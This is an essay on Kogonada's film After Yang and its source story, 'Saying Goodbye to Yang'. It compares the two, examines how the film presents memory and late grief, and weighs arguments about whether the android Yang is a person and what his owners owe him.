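# Kogonada's After Yang: android memory, personhood and what people owe to machines

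## Kogonada, Weinstein's short story and the film

*After Yang* (2021) is an American science fiction film about a family whose android stops working. Kogonada wrote, directed and edited it, and took the premise from "Saying Goodbye to Yang", a short story by the American writer Alexander Weinstein. Yang, the android, looks like a young Chinese man, and Jake and Kyra bought him as an older brother for their adopted Chinese daughter, Mika. While trying to get Yang repaired, Jake learns that Yang had been recording a few seconds of every day, and that he had attachments and a past that nobody in the house knew about.

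The film premiered at Cannes in July 2021. In January 2022 it won the Sundance festival's Alfred P. Sloan prize, for films on scientific or technological themes. A24 released it in American cinemas that March, the same day it began streaming on Showtime. It took less than a million dollars at the box office, though most reviewers praised it.

### The director

Kogonada, a Seoul-born American filmmaker, adapted his working name from that of Kogo Noda, the screenwriter of many films by the Japanese director Yasujirō Ozu. He first became known for video essays, which edit together clips from other people's films to show how those films work. The earliest, from January 2012, collected the odd-angled point-of-view shots in the television series *Breaking Bad*. Others dealt with Ozu, Robert Bresson, Wes Anderson and Hirokazu Kore-eda, and the British Film Institute and the Criterion Collection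 commissioned some of them. These essays made their arguments mainly by arranging images, with words secondary. He has kept some of this attitude as a director, saying in Science & Film's *Director Interview* that a film, unlike a written essay, can leave its ambiguities unresolved. This is a reason for caution when his interviews seem to settle a point that *After Yang* leaves open.

Kogonada's first feature was *Columbus* (2017), about the modernist buildings of Columbus, Indiana, and a son whose father is dying. After his second, *After Yang*, he directed episodes of the series *Pachinko* and *The Acolyte*. He directed a larger studio production, *A Big Bold Beautiful Journey* (2025), from another writer's script, and the film did badly with critics and audiences. *Zi*, whose heroine has visions of her future self, was a smaller production. Kogonada and six other people made it in Hong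 Kong over three weeks with little script. It premiered at Sundance in January 2026 and opened in the United States that November. Benjamin Loeb photographed both *After Yang* and *Zi*, and Haley Lu Richardson acts in both.

### "Saying Goodbye to Yang"

Two bibliographies, Author Wars' *Saying Goodbye to Yang* and The Big Sky Library, list Weinstein's story in issue 22 of the webzine *Zahir*, from April 2010. Synapsis' *After Yang and Posthumanist Care* (2024), a medical humanities essay, and other accounts of the film misdate it to 2016, the year Picador published it as the opening story of Weinstein's first collection, *Children of the New World*.

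The story's narrator, Jim (Jake in the film), is an overworked white father in suburban Michigan. The family is eating Cheerios, and Jim is proposing a trip to pick apples, when Yang starts slamming his head down at the breakfast table. SuperSummary's *Saying Goodbye to Yang*, a study guide to the story, describes what happens next. Jim's wife, Kyra, takes Mika out of the room while Jim forces open a panel in Yang's back and switches him off. Yang will not restart. Carrying him to the car, Jim notices how heavy and cold he is, and realises that he has never put his arms around Yang before.

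Jim sees Yang as a broken machine and an expense. Yang is an older model, his warranty has run out, and a replacement would cost about $8,000. Kogonada told Science & Film that one of the things he loved in the story was that the parents are annoyed by what they think is a malfunctioning appliance, and do not think that their child is dying. In Fantastinet's *Interview with Alexander Weinstein*, Weinstein blamed financial pressure for the father's confusion. Jim has to ask whether the family can afford another son, and Weinstein added that real parents ask much the same question before having another baby.

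Jim also thinks well of his own politics. People in this future either clone themselves or take in children displaced by disasters, as Mika was by an earthquake, and buy robots to help raise them. Jim has done the second and finds cloning distasteful. He looks down on his neighbour George, who paints his face for the Super Bowl and is raising cloned twins, but George recommends a cheap repairman, Russ. Russ calls Yang Korean and sees no difference when Jim corrects him. He also correctly concludes that Yang is beyond repair, and offers to salvage the voice box so that Mika can still talk to it. Jim prefers the polite young technicians at a chain called Quick Fix, where, SuperSummary points out, he pays more for the same service.

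When Jim gets home, George is gentle about the loss, and later he leaves orchids on the doorstep. Weinstein told Fantastinet that he wrote George as a joke at his own expense, since he shares Jim's low opinion of sports fans who paint their faces, and that he likes to write against his own moral positions. He thinks cloning children is a bad idea, but he gave cloned children to George, the kindest man in the story.

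Jim remembers an afternoon when he and Yang raked leaves and shared a beer, and he caught himself imagining Yang with a wife and children. He reads to Mika in bed for the first time in months. In Yang's room he finds dead butterflies and moths, a baseball glove and a construction of matchsticks, none of them related to Yang's programmed duties. The next morning the family buries the body in the backyard. The voice box stays indoors beside a photograph, and when Mika says goodbye to it, it answers, "But, little sister, where are we going?" Jim assures it that they are all there together, and after a pause it recites a fact about China. The story ends with Jim looking at George's flowers and admitting how little he knows about the world. The Millions' *Humanity's Dogged Endurance* (2016), a review of the collection, describes the story as following a man who has "crassly" let himself treat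 Yang as helpful technology and can no longer do so.

### The plot of the film

Jake (Colin Farrell) runs a struggling tea shop, and Kyra (Jodie Turner-Smith) appears to have a corporate job. Yang (Justin H. Min) is a *techno-sapien*, the film's word for a lifelike android sold to households. He is a "culture unit", meant to give Mika (Malea Emma Tjandrawidjaja) company, language lessons and facts about China. Brothers & Sisters Incorporated manufactured him. Jake bought him "certified refurbished", as Science & Film's *After Yang* puts it, from a reseller that has since gone out of business, so its warranty no longer applies.

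Early in the film the four of them compete against other families in a virtual dance contest, and afterwards Yang stops responding. Jake wants a quick, cheap repair, and it is somewhat urgent because a techno-sapien's body decomposes unless preserved. Quick Fix, which in the film is a shop with ties to the manufacturer, runs an expensive test and reports a core malfunction. According to Synapsis, the salesman offers Jake either $1,000 off a newer model if he lets the shop recycle Yang, or Yang's head fitted with a voice box. Jake says he will get a second opinion.

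George (Clifton Collins Jr.) again gives Jake the name of Russ (Ritchie Coster), who works in a dim back room. Opening Yang's core is illegal, but Russ does it anyway and finds a component he takes for spyware. Jake brings it to Cleo (Sarita Choudhury), who studies techno-sapiens at a museum. She identifies it as a *memory bank*, a hidden store of short recordings that only a few models have and that the manufacturer has long denied building. She would like to acquire Yang for the museum, where she says he would have his own area, with some of his memories projected on a loop.

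Jake starts to watch the recordings, and a young woman he has never seen keeps appearing in them. George's daughter identifies her as Ada (Haley Lu Richardson), who is a *clone*, a biological copy of another person. Jake disapproves of clones. Ada had been visiting Yang while the family was out at work and school. When she comes to the house, Jake learns he was right to suspect that she and Yang had a relationship. By now Kyra thinks the search has gone on too long to be good for Mika. The parents accept that Yang will not wake and agree to give him to the museum, and Mika and Ada each say goodbye to his body.

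The recordings go back much further than Jake expected. The Cinemaholic's *After Yang Ending, Explained* describes three archives, one for each household that owned Yang:

- *Alpha* covers a lifetime with his first family. Yang helped a single mother raise her child and stayed with her into old age, when he grew close to her niece, a woman named Ada, who later died in a car accident.
- *Beta* is tiny. It belongs to a woman who had also bought him second-hand and who returned him after five days.
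- *Gamma* holds his years with Jake, Kyra and Mika.

The Ada Jake has met is a clone of the first Ada. Her family had told her that the woman she resembled was a great-aunt, and Yang never mentioned that he had known the first Ada.

Accounts differ on what the parents finally decide about the museum. Saying only that they donate Yang omits a condition they add later. According to The Cinemaholic, they preserve the memories and allow Cleo's research but refuse display, though its wording doesn't make clear whether they refuse to display the memories or the body. The dialogue quoted in Synapsis is clearer. The family do not want Yang on display but think they ought to let people study his memories, so Cleo can do her research but cannot exhibit him.

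In the last scene, Jake is alone in the living room at night, watching Yang's recordings through viewing glasses, when Mika comes in. He takes the glasses off and asks whether she wants some water, which Yang used to fetch for her at that hour. She tells him she does not want to say goodbye to Yang, and he says he does not either. Then she begins to sing a song Yang taught her.

### What the adaptation changed

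Weinstein told Fantastinet, approvingly, that about 70 per cent of the film is new material. The producer Theresa Park had owned the rights to a different story from the collection. Kogonada told Turner in *After Yang Director Kogonada Explores the Inevitability of Alienation* that he read further and preferred the one he later adapted, so Park acquired it. He then visited Weinstein in Michigan, where Weinstein made him tea, cooked him a meal and gave him full permission to make the material his own. Dean writes in *Cinematic Ingredients* that Kogonada did not consult Weinstein again while writing.

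The first problem was the story's length. Kogonada describes it as taking place in a single day, though the burial happens on the second morning. A feature film clearly needed more, so he turned the errand into an investigation. In The Playlist's *Kogonada Talks His Gorgeous New Sci-Fi Film 'After Yang'*, he explained that "after" in his new title means both the time once Yang no longer functions and going after something. Jake sets out to fix a piece of technology and ends up pursuing Yang, trying to understand him. Kogonada told Dean more bluntly that the robot saves the father, not the other way around.

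The story offers hardly any evidence for an investigation. In it, as Kogonada told Science & Film, Yang has no memory bank, and the reader has only the father's recollections. The film keeps some of those recollections and adds Yang's recordings. The memory bank also replaces the story's voice box as the part that still works after Yang's body fails. The family in the story is left with a voice that goes on reciting facts about China, with no awareness that anything has happened to it, whereas the film's family has a record of what Yang attended to without being asked.

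Ada is also new. In the story, Jim doubts that anyone except Mika has ever hugged or kissed Yang. Kogonada told The Playlist that he wanted Yang to have a relationship that Yang had started himself, outside both his programming and "the family project", and admitted that he did not fully understand it. The earlier households in the film also give Yang a life outside Jake's family. Jim's Yang has been a big brother for three years and is in effect a teenager with odd hobbies, while Kogonada says that Jake's Yang, who seemed like a child, is more of a grandfather. When Kyra asks about butterflies in the story, Yang says that they are beautiful and then retreats, as if embarrassed, into a fact about a Chinese species. In the film, the same question leads them into a conversation about death.

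The film drops the story's American invasion of North Korea and the scene in which airport staff search the family because Mika and Yang look Asian. Kogonada had some of this hostility in his script but removed it, partly because he did not want Russ to be a caricature and partly because he was more interested in how Yang sees his own Asianness. He replaced it with Russ's talk of spyware. Kogonada told Science & Film that the suspicion is "not unfounded" and that nobody should dismiss what Russ brings up. Russ is partly right, since the device recorded the family in their home without their knowledge, though it is not a camera for the company's use. George changes little from the story. Kogonada liked that a father who thinks of himself as very liberal has one firm prejudice, against clones, and that the neighbour he regards as a Neanderthal unsettles his opinion of himself.

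The most visible change is the setting. Weinstein's future is recognisably the present with a few additions, such as a quarrel between owners of solar and electric cars. For the film, Kogonada and his designers wrote a history in which an ecological catastrophe had humbled society and forced it to live with nature to survive. He calls the result post-apocalyptic, in the sense that people have already rebuilt. The film only implies this history, mostly through objects. The self-driving cars contain gardens, a gutter on the house recycles water, and wood and plants replace the metal and glass of most science fiction. There are no holograms or floating screens, because Kogonada wanted the technology nearly out of sight.

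The world is comfortable, but not everything has improved since the catastrophe. Companies still sell companions for children and offer trade-in discounts, and Rolling Stone India notes that Yang's manufacturer is quick to sue anyone who opens its products.

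## Yang's recordings, human memory and late grief

Once Russ has opened Yang, Jake can revisit Yang's life through the clips in his memory bank or through his own memories of him. The clips last a few seconds each and show what Yang saw. Kogonada says that a human memory changes whenever someone recalls it, and he cites studies for this without naming them. He told Turner that Yang's clips do not change, although a viewer's perception of them might. The film includes three long scenes of human memory, two of them Jake's and one Kyra's, and presents them differently from the recordings.

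### How the film separates the two

Kogonada wanted to distinguish Yang's recordings from human memories through filming and editing, without tinted images or time codes. For Yang's clips, the cinematographer, Benjamin Loeb, held the camera on his shoulder at about Justin Min's eye level. He used an old Canon zoom lens, according to *American Cinematographer*, and the picture changes from the 2.35:1 widescreen of most of the film to the taller 16:9 of a television. The human memories use the same lenses as the main story. A viewer can therefore recognise a recording at once, but may take a human memory for an ordinary flashback until the lines start to repeat.

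Kogonada set the limit of a few seconds himself. He told The Film Stage that whole scenes would have been "inherently narrative", and he wanted to see what accumulated fragments could reveal about someone the audience does not know. He and his interviewer compared this with Hirokazu Kore-eda's *After Life*, in which the dead each choose one memory to keep. Kogonada recalled a girl who picks Disneyland and then, when someone asks her to think again, settles on something mundane. Yang's clips are mostly mundane too: shadows on a porch, pressed insects, the branches of a tree, the family arranging itself for a photograph. A clip of Ada at a concert stops in the middle of the word "loved". Kogonada told Turner that he made this cut partly by instinct and was saving the song's emotional release for the end credits.

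For the human memories, Kogonada filmed each conversation in full, from both sides and in several takes. He then cut between the takes, so that a line comes back with a different intonation or from another angle. He told Hullfish (2022), in *Art of the Cut*, that he imagines remembering as a kind of audition, in which a person tries a statement one way, decides it wasn't like that, and tries it another way. He had admired similar editing in films by Alain Resnais, Nicolas Roeg and Steven Soderbergh. Loeb knew about the plan, but the actors did not. Min told Doherty (2022), in *Kogonada and Justin H. Min on After Yang*, that he was glad he hadn't known, because he would have tried to do too much.

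Jake enters the archive through a pair of glasses. He sees points of light scattered through a dark space, and each one opens into a clip. Kogonada wanted the audience to feel that they did not understand the archive, so he avoided the look of a computer desktop with files and folders and asked the visual artist Raoul Marks to design something organic. When an interviewer for The Playlist compared the result to a forest of stars, Kogonada said that it resembles a galaxy because he thinks any human being, once opened, contains one. He said it also resembles the fragments of a place that someone is still building, because Yang longs for a time and place of his own. The sound adds to this effect, with birds and wind coming before the sounds of the memories.

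Kogonada departs from his usual straight cuts only once, when Jake asks the system to find every clip containing Ada's face and the images dissolve into one another. Kogonada told Hullfish that he had first tried a chronological sequence, but it made the relationship seem too brief. Blending early meetings with later ones made it seem longer. Each clip is still a fixed recording, but the impression of a long attachment comes from their arrangement. In a podcast interview that indielife reproduces in part, he described both Yang's memory and human memory as cinema, since a filmmaker also captures time, rearranges it and searches for the most meaningful take.

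### The conversation about tea

The longest demonstration of human memory is a conversation between Jake and Yang in the family kitchen. Yang asks why Jake has devoted his life to tea. Jake struggles to answer and admits that he doesn't even like the flavour. According to Sundance Institute's account of the scene, he saw a documentary in college about a man's search for tea. The documentary is a real film, *All in This Tea* (2007), and Jake quotes from it while imitating Werner Herzog, who appears in it. He says, roughly, that no words can express the mysterious nature of tea, though it may be like walking through a damp forest after rain. A24's *After Yang Press Notes*, from the Cannes premiere, mention that Colin Farrell does an excellent Herzog impression and had to make it worse because Jake's would not be so good.

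Yang asks whether Jake believes that a cup of tea can contain a world. Yang knows the history of tea in China and starts to recite it, then stops and says he wishes that tea were not just about facts. He and Jake drink a cup together. In dialogue quoted in MEL Magazine's *Kogonada Is Totally Fine with Never Finding Truth*, Yang then says he likes watching Jake make tea, wishes he felt something about it, and wishes he had "a real memory of tea in China". Jake, who had been a little sarcastic about Yang's store of information, looks startled. When Yang swallows, the soundtrack includes the slosh of liquid in a hollow container.

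Throughout the conversation, phrases echo on the soundtrack after they are spoken, and sometimes Jake appears on screen repeating the words with a different intonation. According to A24's notes, he may be remembering through grief, or Yang may be replaying the talk endlessly in his memory bank. Larsen On Film's review tentatively suggests that Jake's recollection merges with fragments he has watched. In later interviews, Kogonada treats the scene as Jake's memory, and its form supports him. Yang can store only a few seconds from his own position, but this is a full conversation shown from both sides, and a recording could not give the same line two intonations. Larsen's idea still has some merit, because the clips affect how Jake remembers even if none of this footage comes from them.

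Kogonada thinks a recording of the same conversation would feel different. At the time, Jake still regarded Yang more or less as an appliance, and he may have missed much of what Yang said. By the time he recalls the conversation, he has grown fond of Yang, and it seems more intimate. Kogonada told Doherty that both parents have "sweetened" their memories in this way. He doesn't treat this as a simple mistake, since people sometimes need to be more forgiving than they could be with a recording.

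Kyra's memory shows how far the sweetening can go. She sits where Yang once sat and watches a clip he recorded there, just before the two of them talked about butterflies and death. She turns her head as he did, and the memory begins. During filming, Min became tearful and asked whether Yang should be so emotional. Kogonada told him not to worry about it for one take. In the edit, he used the tears and then returned to a calmer take because, he told Hullfish, Kyra's own sadness might be changing how she remembers Yang's feelings. In Lee's *Kogonada on creating 'After Yang'*, he said that the tears both deepen and complicate the memory. They don't prove that Yang felt something, since Kyra may have added them when remembering him.

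### From the clips to an inner life

The recordings are firmer evidence about Yang than human memories are, because nobody's affection can have altered them, but they cover much less. Shakefire's *'After Yang' Review* notes that Jake can tell what Yang saw or heard, but not what he was feeling. Any conclusion about Yang's inner life has to start from which moments he kept.

Little of what Yang saved has any practical use. The BFI review *After Yang finds gif-sized glimpses of life after AI death* calls the clips absurdly banal and says Yang recorded them "as and when it occurred to him". It infers from this that he seems to have loved the whole family and had an interior life they knew nothing about. Rolling Stone India goes further and says the clips show that an artificial intelligence can have "a very real soul". Kogonada has also said that the clips give a sense of what Yang valued.

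The clips of Mika are the weakest evidence that Yang recorded things for reasons beyond his job, because looking after her was his job and a device might well store whatever relates to it. The clip of shadows on a porch is no help in teaching Mandarin, and the clip in which Yang looks at himself in a mirror and smiles faintly, apparently alone, has no obvious use either.

A selection rule in software could still produce the archive Jake finds, even if Yang cared about nothing in it. Suppose a program scores each moment for novelty, contrast, movement and faces, and saves the highest-scoring moment of each day. It would keep cherry blossoms floating in the air, because they are visually unusual, and the mirror, because there is a face in it. If it favoured familiar faces, it would also keep Ada, perhaps from the first time she came near, since she has the face of a woman Yang had already known.

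The rule would not explain why Yang kept seeing Ada while the family was out. His conduct is evidence that a sceptic would need another mechanism to explain. Even proof that a rule had chosen the clips would not prove that Yang felt nothing, because people care about what they remember without deciding most of it.

Deep Focus Review asks why Yang's life should be any less genuine than a human's, if a human life is also a patchy assemblage of memories in the mind of the person living it. This is a good answer to someone who thinks that a few seconds a day are too little to make up a life. It does not establish that anyone experienced those seconds, since a box of holiday slides is also a patchy record and experiences nothing.

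Kogonada has no hidden answer about how human Yang is. He told The Film Stage that he never put himself in the mind of Yang's programmer and did not want to understand Yang fully. When Min got the part, he asked Kogonada how robotic Yang should be, and Kogonada would not say. Min told Wilkinson, in *Future imperfect*, that some takes came out a little more human and others a little more artificial, and the editing mixed them. Bodrojan writes in *Memory Bank* that Kogonada never questions the validity of Yang's soul. That fairly describes how the film feels, but Kogonada took some care not to build a definite answer into the writing or the performance.

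### Catching up with grief

Jake comes to miss Yang without settling what Yang was. In Cannes Film Festival's *After Yang as seen by Kogonada*, Kogonada said he was interested in "a form of loss that emerges retroactively". He told Wilkinson that if the story began with the death of a son, everyone would understand the parents' grief immediately. Mika feels the loss immediately, but for her parents Yang's failure is at first an inconvenience, and Jake is frustrated at losing a babysitter. "In order to grieve, you have to love first", Kogonada said, so Jake has to catch up with a grief he did not know he had. Kogonada has also said that people must take in someone's presence before they can really feel that person's absence.

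The recordings let Jake take in Yang's presence after Yang is gone. In the podcast interview, Kogonada said the whole film slowly reveals who Yang was. With each discovery, Jake cares less about repairing him.

The clips of Mika affect Jake differently. Kogonada told Hullfish that he meant their montage to be "a bit of a sting". Jake has been preoccupied with his failing shop, and now he watches, through Yang's eyes, the parts of his daughter's childhood that he missed. Kogonada sees something of himself in this. He told Dean that living a very detached life before he had a family had protected him from loss, and that having children left him frighteningly exposed to it. He also told Lee that, as the youngest of four, he was surprised by how deeply he missed his sisters when they left home. He called such partings "small deaths" and said they now interest him more than death itself.

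The same clips show Jake both Yang's attention and his own neglect, so it is hard to say how much of his grief is for Yang. Some of it is regret about Mika. He can still act on that, and by the last scene he is the one offering her water at night, but it is too late to do anything for Yang. Kogonada told Wilkinson that the loss really breaks Jake only at the end, when he realises that Yang was a son to him and that he can no longer tell him so.

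Jake's grief is also circular. The recordings make him fonder of Yang, his fondness makes him remember their conversations more warmly, and those memories give him more to miss. A sceptic could object that he ends up mourning someone he has partly invented. But the clips put some limit on what he can invent. Whatever Jake now feels, and whatever Yang felt, they show that Yang was with Mika and looking at her at times when Jake was not.

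### The case against recording everything

Kogonada has several reservations about recording as much of life as possible, although the film could seem to recommend it because Jake gains so much from the archive. He called Russ's spyware theory not unfounded and told Science & Film that spyware is a problem that needs a real conversation. The BFI's critic finds the suspicion far-fetched for such an ordinary family, but a company that wanted to know how its customers live would have every reason to record ordinary ones. Because the manufacturer denied ever building memory banks, Jake, Kyra and Ada had no chance to refuse one.

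Bodrojan finds more signs of surveillance at the edges of the story, where the state makes privacy advocates disappear and the characters seem to assume that someone monitors their video calls. The plot moves away from surveillance after Cleo explains the device, and the danger stays mostly in the background.

Watching these clips also raises a question of Yang's privacy, since he never chose to show them to Jake. When asked whether access to a dead person's memories would be beneficial or invasive, Kogonada said it could be both. He said that in getting to know anyone, you risk finding something disturbing, and that a real person's archive would not be "a fairy tale of goodness". He was not sure he would want such access to a human being, and thought the ordinary ways of knowing people might be the best.

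He also worries about how recording affects the person doing it. He told Bodrojan that while his children were growing up, he used to film events for fear of forgetting them, but he deliberately chose to do much less of it. He now values the way memory dismisses some events and reshapes others, and wants to protect that. He told Turner that a phone video gives people certainty, but "there's something that's also lost in that certainty."

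The film only partly supports him. Without the recordings, Jake would not have learned about Yang's first family, and might never have noticed Ada. But Yang's archive, like human memory, leaves out nearly all of each day, and only the little it keeps is fixed on video.

In November 2026, when *Zi* opened in Seattle, Seattle Movies Daily (2026), in *A Temporal Dilemma*, asked Kogonada what cinema means to him as a way of preserving memory. He talked about films that affect him "at a very temporal level", an effect he first noticed because he could not shake them off days later, and about always feeling "both in time and out of time", but said little about preservation. A finished film is as fixed as one of Yang's clips, but Kogonada seems to care most about what happens to it afterwards in the viewer. He had told The Film Stage that some films get under the skin and almost become one's own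 memory. *After Life* was one of them, though he did not ask Loeb to watch it before they made *After Yang*.

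## Whether Yang is a person and what his owners owe him

Kogonada has never said outright that Yang is a person. He came closest to a moral claim when Science & Film asked whether an ethical question lay behind a world with robotic companions. He answered that the film has in its background the idea that once something is "on" it has a kind of consciousness, whether or not anyone defines it as human. He added that "there is some significance to being off" for a human, a clone, an AI, an animal or a tree.

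He was talking loosely, but the remark contains an argument:

1. Anything that is on has a kind of consciousness.
2. Anything with a kind of consciousness matters, human or not.
3. When something that matters goes off, that is significant.
4. Yang was on, and now he is off.

It follows that Yang's being off is significant. The steps are in order, but each premise needs some work.

### What counts as being on

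Kogonada's list includes a tree, which has no switch, but no appliances. So "on" can't just mean that the power is running. If it did, the first premise would make a vacuum cleaner conscious, which almost nobody believes. If "on" instead means being aware in some way, the first premise is true by definition, but the fourth is open to dispute, because nobody in the film knows whether Yang was ever aware. The argument wrongly treats the fact that he was running, which anyone could see, as proof that he was aware.

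"On" might also mean alive. In the Austin Chronicle's *After Yang* (2022), the reviewer calls Yang a biological robot and asks whether he is really dead, or whether he could ever be classed as alive. His body does decompose. But bacteria are alive too, so being alive doesn't seem to be enough for consciousness.

Kogonada gave Yu a narrower version in *With his Sci-Fi android, a filmmaker considers what it means to be alive* (2022): "Once you're turned on, then you know that you can be turned off". This excludes the vacuum cleaner and the tree but fits Yang, who can discuss endings. It is too strict as a test of who matters, though, because a newborn baby doesn't know it can die and its death still matters. It works better as a description of why death frightens those who can think about it.

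### Whether consciousness is enough

The second premise is more plausible but probably needs a qualification. A device with a faint awareness of colour but no likes or dislikes would be conscious, yet it is hard to see how anyone could treat it badly. Experience seems to matter only if it can go well or badly for whoever has it.

On this point the evidence about Yang is mixed. Synapsis observes that he does not necessarily feel happiness. In the conversation about tea, quoted in MEL Magazine, he tells Jake, "I wish I felt something about tea". Taken literally, he denies one feeling but reports a wish, and someone with wishes can be disappointed, so he passes the stricter test if he means what he says.

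Passing it would still not make Yang a person. "Some significance" is a weak requirement, and the things on a list that runs from humans to trees can matter to very different degrees. A cat has moral status and can still have an owner. An argument that nobody should own Yang would need something more, such as a life that he directs for himself. A reviewer for The Curb, an Australian film site, comes closer to this by saying that Yang's realness is not only something Mika projects on him, and finding it in "the choices Yang made on his own". His friendship with Ada is the best example, because nobody bought him to be her friend.

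### Who loses when Yang goes off

The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death cannot harm the person who dies, since by then there is nobody left to harm. The usual reply is that death harms people by depriving them of the good things they would otherwise have had. Yang would have had more nights fetching water with Mika and more visits from Ada. He has lost something if these were good for him and not just things he did. Otherwise, only Mika, Ada and the parents have lost something.

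The script leans towards the first answer. Synapsis quotes a line of dialogue saying that Yang's existence mattered, and not just to the family. This is a character's claim, but it goes further than saying that people miss him.

A machine can also be off temporarily or permanently. Yang presumably spent some time switched off in a reseller's stock, a gap that resembles dreamless sleep because his memories of earlier households survived it. His last shutdown is more like a death because nobody can restart him. When someone in the film offers to restore his body, they warn that the work "won't help with his 'off' state", which sounds like both a technical description and a tactful way of saying that he is dead.

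Kogonada's interest in the subject goes back to about third grade. He told Yu that he was alone in his room, wondering what it had felt like before he was born, when he realised that he would "have that again". He ran to his father in tears. Yang's attitude is much closer to that of the Roman poet Lucretius, who offered the same thought as a consolation, arguing that the time before our birth did us no harm, so the time after our death won't either.

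### Why Yang does not want to be human

Jake asks Ada whether Yang ever wished he were human, and she replies that this is a very human thing to assume. *yangs matter too* (2024), a post on an Emory University class blog, paraphrases her as asking what is so good about being human.

Kogonada has his own doubts about the wish. He told Science & Film that he was drawn to Weinstein's premise as "the Pinocchio story: wanting to be human", and then immediately began to argue with it. Humans accept that they came into the world by accident and have to look for a purpose. A robot knows that someone constructed it, and knows why. "Maybe that would be satisfying", he thought. In another interview he brought up pets. He never wonders whether his cat wants to be human, because cats seem content as they are, and he sometimes almost wishes he were one. (He had told Bodrojan that most of the pictures he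 takes at home are now of a cat he has fallen in love with.)

The comparison with a cat is a good argument against the view that Yang's worth depends on how human he is. Nobody excuses cruelty to a cat by saying that it does not want to be a person. But the comparison is incomplete, because Yang is not content in the way a cat is. He wishes he had a real memory of tea in China. Kogonada has said that he was more interested in Yang's longing for a place and an identity than in any longing to be human.

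I am less sure that a known purpose would help, as Kogonada half suggests.

Yang exists because Brothers & Sisters wanted to sell him. One android might find that restful and another humiliating. The manufacturer's purpose for Yang also doesn't show what he would choose, and Ada's visits to him were not part of it.

### What Yang tells Kyra

Yang speaks most fully about death in a conversation with Kyra beside his butterfly collection. He recites a line he attributes to Lao Tzu: "What the caterpillar calls the end, the rest of the world ..." Kyra asks whether he believes that anything comes after life. According to The Curb, he replies that he does not and cannot know, and suggests that nobody programmed him for such a belief. Kyra says that humans do seem to be programmed for it, and that this may not always be a good thing. Yang tells her he is fine if there is nothing in the end, since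 there cannot be something without nothing.

Yang starts one answer with the word "honestly", and Kyra asks whether he has the option of being dishonest. His calm about death might be an act for her benefit if he can lie, but if he can't, his words might be accurate without being sincere, like a thermometer reading. W Magazine draws a similar distinction in describing him as "not someone honest, but something created to tell the truth".

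Kogonada wrote these exchanges with Yang as if he were having the conversation himself, and some of Yang's lines surprised him. When Yang says "honestly", or says he has lost his train of thought, Kogonada could not tell whether Yang was putting a human at ease with a small imperfection or reporting something true.

What Yang says helps a little in deciding whether he is a person. A companion designed only to comfort people would probably tell Kyra that something does come after death, and one designed to please a tea seller would claim to love tea. Yang does neither. But a designer might have noticed that modest, slightly wistful answers are more endearing than flattery, so Yang's answers could still be a sales technique. The audience also hears them through the memories of two people who have begun to miss him.

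Another reason not to rely on them too heavily is that Yang's composure is at least partly Kogonada's own, which he has reached about a childhood fear. Kogonada told Yu that he doesn't know if he needs "the comfort of something existing afterwards", and Yu points out that he was echoing Yang.

All this uncertainty seems to contradict Bodrojan's view that Kogonada never questions Yang's soul. But Bodrojan also says that Kogonada never entertains the idea that Jake's poor treatment of Yang is morally defensible, and this claim is convincing. A person can doubt whether Yang feels anything and still be confident that Jake should have treated him better, because people lose little by being kind to something that feels nothing. The BFI reviewer complains that the film "dodges the reckoning with big questions that its premise promises". Bodrojan sees the same omission but thinks that lesser films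 dwell on such dilemmas. Bodrojan is more convincing on how to treat Yang, but the BFI's complaint is fair on ownership, which the characters hardly discuss.

### What people propose to do with his body

The characters have to decide what to do with Yang once he stops working, and each proposal implies a different view of what he is.

Synapsis notes that the salesman at Quick Fix never uses Yang's name. Recycling Yang would treat him as material with some trade-in value, and replacing him would treat "brother" as a job that a newer model could do as well. The offer to keep his head and fit it with a voice box assumes the family mainly wants something to talk to. Jake is inconsistent at this stage. He wants a cheap repair, but he also tells someone, "My son… He's not doing so well right now, health-wise".

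Russ's back room contains hoses, tools and a few severed feet. Synapsis compares the scene to surgery, with a retractor holding Yang's chest open and Jake standing by like a doctor in a white coat. The law against opening the core protects the manufacturer's secrets but does not protect Yang. Jake owns the body, the company controls what is inside it, and neither would need Yang's permission to do anything to him.

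Preserving Yang is the most cautious choice. The family has him hooked up to a simulator while they look for help. This would suit either a patient who might recover or a valuable object, so it commits them to very little about whether he is a person.

Cleo's museum wants Yang as a specimen and is willing to pay. Her offer is respectful in that she calls his existence an invaluable contribution. But a brief shot of the exhibits shows two grey, skinless humanoids in unsettling poses, with their insides exposed. *Synapsis* compares them to *Body Worlds* and similar shows of preserved human corpses, which became popular in the early 2000s. Investigators found that many bodies in such travelling exhibitions had no record that the dead had consented, and that nearly all of the bodies came from China. On this reading, displaying Yang would be involuntary, and visitors would learn less about techno-sapiens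 than Cleo promises, because how the museum obtained him would distort what they saw.

The people in those exhibitions, however, could have given or refused consent while they were alive, and everyone agrees that someone should have asked them. Whether anyone needed to ask Yang is in dispute. If he is only property, his consent is irrelevant. The objection to displaying him therefore depends on his having some standing, so it cannot be used to prove that he has it.

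Jake and Kyra end up acting as though he has. Their compromise, to allow him to be studied but not displayed, is humane but rather odd. Yang agreed to neither, and a stranger watching his private moments with Ada might intrude on him more than one looking at his body. The best argument for the study is that the recordings could change how people treat techno-sapiens who are still on.

Kogonada described museums as sacred to him but also profane, with histories that are often invasive. He said he had no answer about what makes them valuable.

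What the family owed Yang while he was working gets less attention. Nobody in the film suggests he should have been able to refuse a buyer or have time to himself while the family was home. If Yang was a person, denying him these things was a greater wrong than anything the museum could do to him.

### Jake and the clones

Jake's attitude to clones shows that people rank others below themselves for reasons other than doubt about consciousness. Ada is a clone, so she is biologically human, and nobody has any special reason to doubt that she feels pain or makes plans. Jake disapproves of clones anyway, because of how they come into the world.

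Kogonada allows that there is a case against cloning humans. That case does not count against the clones themselves, just as an objection to how a couple conceived a child is not an objection to the child. Jake confuses objections to cloning with objections to clones. Kogonada said that people create "otherness" whatever their politics.

If being a clone is no reason to rank Ada lower, then being built by a company is no reason to rank Yang lower. Unlike Ada, though, Yang may not feel anything. Jake's attitude is almost the reverse of what this difference would suggest, since he calls the android his son while he is still uneasy about the clone.

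Kogonada kept the hierarchy in the background because he wanted androids and clones to be as ordinary to these characters as a washing machine is now. He recalled that a new appliance could be a big event in Ozu's films of the 1950s.

### Attachment to machines

On 8 April 2022, Kogonada appeared in Los Angeles with Maja Matarić, a roboticist at the University of Southern California, after a screening for scientists and filmmakers. Film Independent's *Recap and Full Panel* (2022) reports that he said he was interested less in Yang than in "humans and their emotional attachment to technology". He contrasted losing Yang with losing a vacuum cleaner. Matarić thought the difference might be smaller than he supposed. She said that owners of Roombas, the robotic vacuum cleaners, get really attached to them, and that when one breaks down, they often refuse the manufacturer's offer of a replacement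 because they want their own back.

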